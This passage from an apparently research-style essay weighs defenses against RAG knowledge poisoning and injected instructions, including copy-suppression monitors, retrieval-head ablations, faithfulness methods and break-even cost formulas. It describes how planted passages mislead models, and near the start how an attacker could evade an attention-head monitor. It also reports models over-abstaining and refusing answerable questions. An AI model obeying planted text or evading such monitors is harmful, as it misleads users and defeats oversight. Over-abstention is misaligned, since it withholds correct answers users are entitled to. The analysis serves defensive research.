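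The monitor would react to an injected order when the agent quotes the attacker's sentence in its reasoning. It has an advantage over stronger suppression here, because an agent that quotes the order only to reject it has still found an attack, and an alarm is useful. However, the agent also quotes harmless tool results, and it can obey an order without quoting it.

An attacker who knew about the monitor could try leaving the target answer out of the planted text. For example, a page might state that Apple's CEO now also runs OpenAI, without naming him. The model would have to supply "Tim Cook" from memory, and the page would contain no "Tim" for the head to attend to. Choudhary and colleagues' results suggest that such indirect texts are weaker attacks, but they tested this on a filter that averages attention across all heads. A monitor that depends on one or two heads might be easier to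 evade.

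## The cost to legitimate documents

RAG systems retrieve documents because the model's memory is outdated or incomplete, so a document often has to override that memory. Any defense that makes documents less influential therefore risks losing some of the benefit of retrieval, which can be very large. In *When Context Misleads*, Jin, Yang and Chen (2026) asked Qwen3-32B questions first without documents and then with a passage containing the answer among some irrelevant ones. Accuracy rose from 35.4% to 74.8% on Natural Questions, from 62.0% to 88.8% on TriviaQA, and from 32.4% to 90.4% on SQuAD, whose questions are about specific paragraphs. The benefit is smaller in practice because a real retriever doesn't always find the right passage.

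### A true update and a planted lie

Suppose a model learned in training that California's minimum wage is $9 an hour, which was true in 2015. One user asks for the January 2016 figure, and the system retrieves an accurate passage that gives $10. Another user asks for the January 2015 figure, and the system retrieves a planted passage that also gives $10. A copy-suppression head would lower the logit of "10" both times, because the number in the passage conflicts with the "9" the model learned. The passages differ only in the date, which doesn't affect that conflict.

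Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, built 959 multiple-choice questions along these lines, some of them from official minimum-wage records. Each question comes with a correct passage and a false one that differs only in the answer. A third passage is true but is about a different year, place or namesake, and it supports the same wrong answer as the false one. The table shows how often six open models chose that wrong answer on questions they could answer correctly without any passage.

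| Passages in the prompt | Wrong answer chosen (%) |
|---|---|
| False passage | 75.4 |
| True passage about something else | 29.3 |
| False passage and correct passage | 21.0 |
| True passage about something else and correct passage | 0.9 |

Adding the correct passage nearly eliminated the errors caused by true but irrelevant facts, but the false passage still misled the models about a fifth of the time. The models chose the wrong answer 38.1% of the time when the false passage came first, compared with 3.9% when the correct passage came first.

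Legitimate documents can evidently mislead a model too. When Wang and colleagues asked the models directly whether the true passage applied to the question, the models recognized only 62.4% of the mismatches. Even a defense that identified every document from an attacker would not prevent these errors.

### What happens when a model copies less

The clearest evidence that weaker copying harms honest use comes from research on retrieval heads, which copy information from a long prompt into the answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence in a long unrelated text and asked the model about it. They counted a head as copying a token if the model wrote that token while the head attended to it, in the hidden sentence, more than to any other. A head's retrieval score is

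(tokens of the hidden sentence that the head copied) / (all tokens of the hidden sentence)

Only about 3% to 6% of heads had a retrieval score above 0.1. When Wu and colleagues switched off the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, every model they tested scored below 50 out of 100 at finding the hidden sentence. Switching off random heads did much less damage. In one example, the correct answer, given in the hidden sentence, was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco. Without its retrieval heads, the model gave a fluent but wrong answer, which was to go to the beach.

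In another test, Mistral 7B answered questions about news articles too recent for it to have learned. Switching off retrieval heads lowered its F1 score, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, by 9.2% in one condition and 23.1% in another. Switching them off had little effect when the model answered general knowledge questions directly from memory, but did much more damage when it reasoned in writing, apparently because it then has to keep looking back at the question and its own earlier steps.

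Newer models also depend on these heads. Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, hid random five-character codes, which no model could know from training. Switching off 87 of these heads in OLMo-2-7B reduced its accuracy from 100% to zero, while switching off 87 random heads had no effect. *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement* (2026) reports that switching off the top five or ten retrieval heads removed much of the benefit agents got from retrieving records of earlier tasks.

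Identifying exactly which heads these are is harder. Bayram reports that two ways of detecting them in Qwen2.5-7B agreed on only 22% of the heads. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that a score based on exact copying can miss heads that retrieve by meaning. The active heads also change as the model writes. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) found that about 13 of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B copy at any given token, but 238 do so at some point. Switching off the heads that were active at each token did far more damage than switching off the same number from a fixed list.

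This may help explain why silencing five heads did not stop the copying in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Weakening enough heads to stop the model from copying a planted answer would probably also stop it from copying a policy number or a delivery date from a legitimate document. Nobody appears to have run these tests with stronger copy suppression, but it would oppose the same copying.

### When memory overrides a good document

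Models sometimes contradict an accurate document even when all their heads are working normally. Researchers call an answer faithful if it agrees with the documents the model was given, so a faithful answer can be false if it agrees with a planted document.

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, looked for the causes of unfaithful answers in Llama 2 7B, using accurate documents and replies that people had checked by hand. They computed two kinds of score. The context score estimates how much the model uses what a head reads. It takes the 10% of document tokens that the head attends to most and compares their final hidden states with that of the token being written. The memory score measures how much a feed-forward block, where models seem to store much of their factual knowledge, changes the predicted next token:

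P = JSD(prediction before the block ‖ prediction after the block)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

In 1,006 of the 1,024 heads, the average context score was lower for unfaithful answers than for faithful ones. The late feed-forward blocks had higher memory scores for unfaithful answers. The heads with the largest differences tended to be copying heads, although the correlation was only 0.41. Usually these heads had attended to the right text, but the model lost the information later. Adding noise to the copying heads' attention or amplifying the late feed-forward blocks made faithful answers less probable, and the same changes elsewhere in the model had less effect.

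The result for feed-forward blocks is better supported than the one for copying heads. *InterpDetect* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis with financial questions and a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B. Late feed-forward blocks again had higher memory scores in unfaithful answers, but context scores showed no such correlation with copying heads.

Sun and colleagues' remedy is the reverse of copy suppression. When their scores suggest that the model is departing from the documents, they multiply the copying heads' output by a number above 1 and the late feed-forward blocks' output by a number below 1. GPT-4o, as judge, rated the resulting answers somewhat more truthful. If the document were planted and the model were correctly departing from it, the same remedy would push the model toward the document's false claim.

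Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, suppressed memory more thoroughly. They found the feed-forward blocks in Llama 3 8B that are unusually active during unfaithful answers, and multiplied the activations in eight of them by a number λ between 0 and 1. Setting λ to zero, which switches the blocks off, worked best. They then fine-tuned the model to rely on documents.

The test was built by asking a model each question several times without a document and keeping an answer if it came up in at least half the attempts. Two other models then checked whether that answer contradicted the accurate document. It did for 7,318 of 52,682 questions (14%), with rates ranging from 8% on Natural Questions to 24% on HotpotQA. A defense that favors memory would do the most harm on these questions, because the model is consistently wrong and the document is right.

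Huang and colleagues measured faithfulness on these questions by context recall (ConR), the share of answers that match the document, and memory recall (MemR), the share that match what the model remembered. The model's relative preference for memory is

MR = MemR / (MemR + ConR)

On average across six sets of questions, ParamMute raised context recall from 63.4% to 69.5% and lowered memory recall from 10.9% to 6.2%. Fine-tuning alone, without switching off any blocks, reached 69.5% and 7.0%, so it accounts for most of the change. Switching off ten or more blocks sharply reduced context recall, so the blocks evidently do more than store facts.

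The gains were much larger on ConFiQA, a benchmark whose passages are deliberately false. On its simplest questions, context recall rose from 26.2% to 81.2%. This is a success on ConFiQA, which tests whether a model follows its documents, but in a test of knowledge poisoning it would be a large increase in attack success. ParamMute makes a model rely more on its documents, while a defense based on copy suppression makes it rely less on them. As with JuICE, someone has to choose beforehand which effect they want.

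### Blocking the planted answer is not enough

A defense can also stop the model from giving a planted answer without making it give the right one. Dahal and Xiong compared the replies to each question with and without a defense, and with and without planted passages. If P is the share of questions where the defense removes the planted answer from the reply and J is the share where it introduces that answer, the net reduction is

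N = P − J

One defense, an adapted version of TrustRAG, filters suspicious passages and then tries to resolve conflicts between the remaining passages and the model's memory. On 100 HotpotQA questions with one planted passage each, it removed the planted answer from 20 replies and introduced it into 20 others, so N was zero. Dahal and Xiong then read all 40 pairs of replies and found that 16 of the removals were real, but only six of the introductions were. In the other 14, the defended model mentioned the planted answer while questioning or rejecting it. A language-model judge also found that endorsements of the planted answer fell from 35 to 11.

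It is unclear whether TrustRAG gave users more correct answers. On questions without planted passages, the judge could not tell whether 147 of its 200 HotpotQA answers were correct, because its replies were often so long and hedged. The loss of correct answers was easier to measure for KeywordAgg, a defense that combines keywords from separate answers to each passage. Of the 73 Natural Questions answers that were correct without KeywordAgg and that the judge could classify with it, 17 became wrong. These numbers are rough because the judge and human readers agreed only moderately about correctness.

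With one planted passage, a simple instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised the number of endorsed planted answers from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions.

Dahal and Xiong also found that one planted passage was usually enough to produce the planted answer. On Natural Questions with five planted passages per question, the planted answer appeared in 92 of 100 replies, and in 91 of those 92 cases at least one of the five passages could produce it without the other four. A filter that removes four of five planted passages might therefore achieve little. However, removing planted passages left few or no clean ones in the prompt, so this doesn't establish that the planted answer usually appears when one planted passage is mixed with four accurate ones. In the separate test with one planted passage among five, the planted answer appeared in 64 replies.

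Intent-Guided Decoding, the method that Jin, Yang and Chen propose, does better at restoring the right answer because it explicitly consults the model's memory. It runs the model on the user's full prompt, on the most relevant snippet alone, and on three prompts that ask for an answer from memory. If the model strongly and consistently prefers the remembered answer, and the full prompt doesn't favor the snippet's answer, the system simply returns the remembered one. Otherwise it adjusts the probability of each next token:

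p_final ∝ p_user · (p_context / p_memory)^λ

A negative λ favors the model's memory, and a positive λ favors the document. The choice of sign depends partly on how confident the model is in each answer and partly on whether the user asked for the truth or for an answer that follows the document.

On questions with misleading passages, the share of misled answers fell from 57.9% to 22.5%, while the share of correct answers rose from 25.8% to 58.3%. Correct answers therefore replaced most of the blocked ones, which was possible only because the model often knew the answer. Copy suppression has no separate step that retrieves a remembered answer, so it would probably restore fewer correct answers.

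### When a defense breaks even

Most questions that people ask a RAG system presumably don't involve a planted document, so even a small cost per clean question can outweigh a large benefit per attack. Let q be the share of queries that an attack reaches, r the share of those that the defense corrects, and d the share of clean queries that it spoils. Out of N queries, the defense corrects q·r·N answers and spoils (1 − q)·d·N. It increases the number of correct answers only if

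q·r > (1 − q)·d

Suppose attacks reach 1% of queries and the defense corrects 80% of those. Out of 10,000 queries, 100 are attacked and the defense corrects 80. To correct more answers than it spoils, it must spoil fewer than 80 of the 9,900 clean queries, so d, the fraction of clean queries it spoils, has to stay below about 0.81%.

This treats all wrong answers as equally bad, but a planted answer may send someone to a fraudulent website. Let w be the harm of a planted answer relative to an ordinary mistake, and b the share of attacked queries where the defense replaces the planted answer with some other wrong answer. The rule becomes

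q·[w·r + (w − 1)·b] > (1 − q)·d

Replacing a planted answer with another wrong answer has no benefit if w is 1. If w is 10, the defense in the example can ruin the answers to up to about 8% of clean queries before it does more harm than good.

Intent-Guided Decoding is a good test of the rule because Jin, Yang and Chen measured it with both accurate and misleading passages. The next table averages the results over the three question sets of each kind. The last column gives the w needed to break even when attacks reach 1% of queries, ignoring b.

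| Model | Accuracy lost, accurate passages (points) | Accuracy gained, misleading passages (points) | Break-even q | w needed at q = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 2.4 | 48.4 | 4.7% | 4.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.8 | 29.2 | 8.8% | 9.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.8 | 43.9 | 9.8% | 10.8 |
| Phi-4 14B | 4.1 | 24.4 | 14.3% | 16.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.9 | 23.2 | 14.5% | 16.8 |

Even with the best model, the defense increases the number of correct answers only if more than about one query in 21 involves a misleading passage. At lower rates, it is worthwhile only if planted answers are several times as harmful as ordinary mistakes. That may well be true for medical or financial questions, but it is hard to argue for trivia.

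Ignoring the documents completely would be a much worse defense. Qwen3-32B would gain 53.0 points on the misleading passages and lose 41.4 on the accurate ones, so it would break even only if 44% of queries were attacked. Strong copy suppression that doesn't distinguish accurate passages from misleading ones could have a break-even rate closer to 44% than to 4.7%.

These estimates probably overstate how well the defense would work against real attacks. The misleading passages came from fixed benchmarks, not from an attacker trying to defeat the method, and the models could often answer correctly without retrieval. The tests with accurate passages didn't focus on facts that had changed since training, for which a model may give an outdated answer with high confidence. On the other hand, q is an average over all queries. An attacker who targets one question can reach nearly everyone who asks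 it, so a defense could be worthwhile for that question even if it does more harm than good overall.

### Limiting the damage

One way to reduce d is to change only how the model treats untrusted text. Russinovich found that CounterSteer has no effect on prompts without tool results, but reduces utility somewhat when there are tool results. This is useful for an assistant that mostly works with the user's own text. In a RAG system, almost every query comes with retrieved documents, so the defense would affect almost every query.

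A company could also mark its own price list as trusted and the rest of the web as untrusted. This works as long as the price list contains the answer. But people often search the web because their trusted sources don't have the answer, and the defense would then suppress an accurate report from an unfamiliar website along with the lies.

Another option is to intervene only when a detector flags a query. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of clean queries. If the flagged clean queries are a random sample, the break-even q for Intent-Guided Decoding with Qwen3-32B falls from 4.7% to about 0.3%. But they may not be random, because a detector that responds to conflicts between documents and memory will tend to flag queries whose documents contain accurate updates, and a memory-based defense tends to cause errors on those same queries. In the worst case, the detector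 flags every clean query on which the defense causes an error, and the break-even q is about 5%, slightly worse than the 4.7% without a detector.

The model's confidence is unlikely to distinguish legitimate documents from poisoned ones. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) found that accurate and misleading passages both make models more confident. A copy-suppression monitor that mainly measured confidence would have the same problem.

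The system can refuse to answer when it suspects an attack. Dahal and Xiong tested a detector that looks for unusual gaps between the retrieval scores of the passages. With one planted passage and a threshold set to flag 1% of clean queries, it caught 59 of the 60 HotpotQA replies that contained the planted answer. At those rates, if 100 out of 10,000 queries would otherwise produce a planted answer, the system stops about 98 of them and refuses about 99 harmless questions. With five planted passages, the detector caught none of 96 such replies, because the planted passages filled the whole context and left no clean passages to compare them with.

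Models can also decide for themselves when to abstain, but they tend to do it too often. Wang and colleagues told their models to use only passages relevant to the question, and to answer that they had insufficient information if there were none. The instruction roughly halved the errors caused by true but irrelevant passages, mainly because the models abstained much more. It also lowered accuracy when the correct passage was in the prompt.

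Abstaining also helps attackers who only want to keep users from finding the right answer, because they could plant any passage that triggers a refusal. And if the only document with the right answer comes from an untrusted source, the system withholds that answer to avoid the risk of giving a false one. The system could instead show both the remembered and the retrieved answer with their sources and dates, but users often don't know enough to choose between them.
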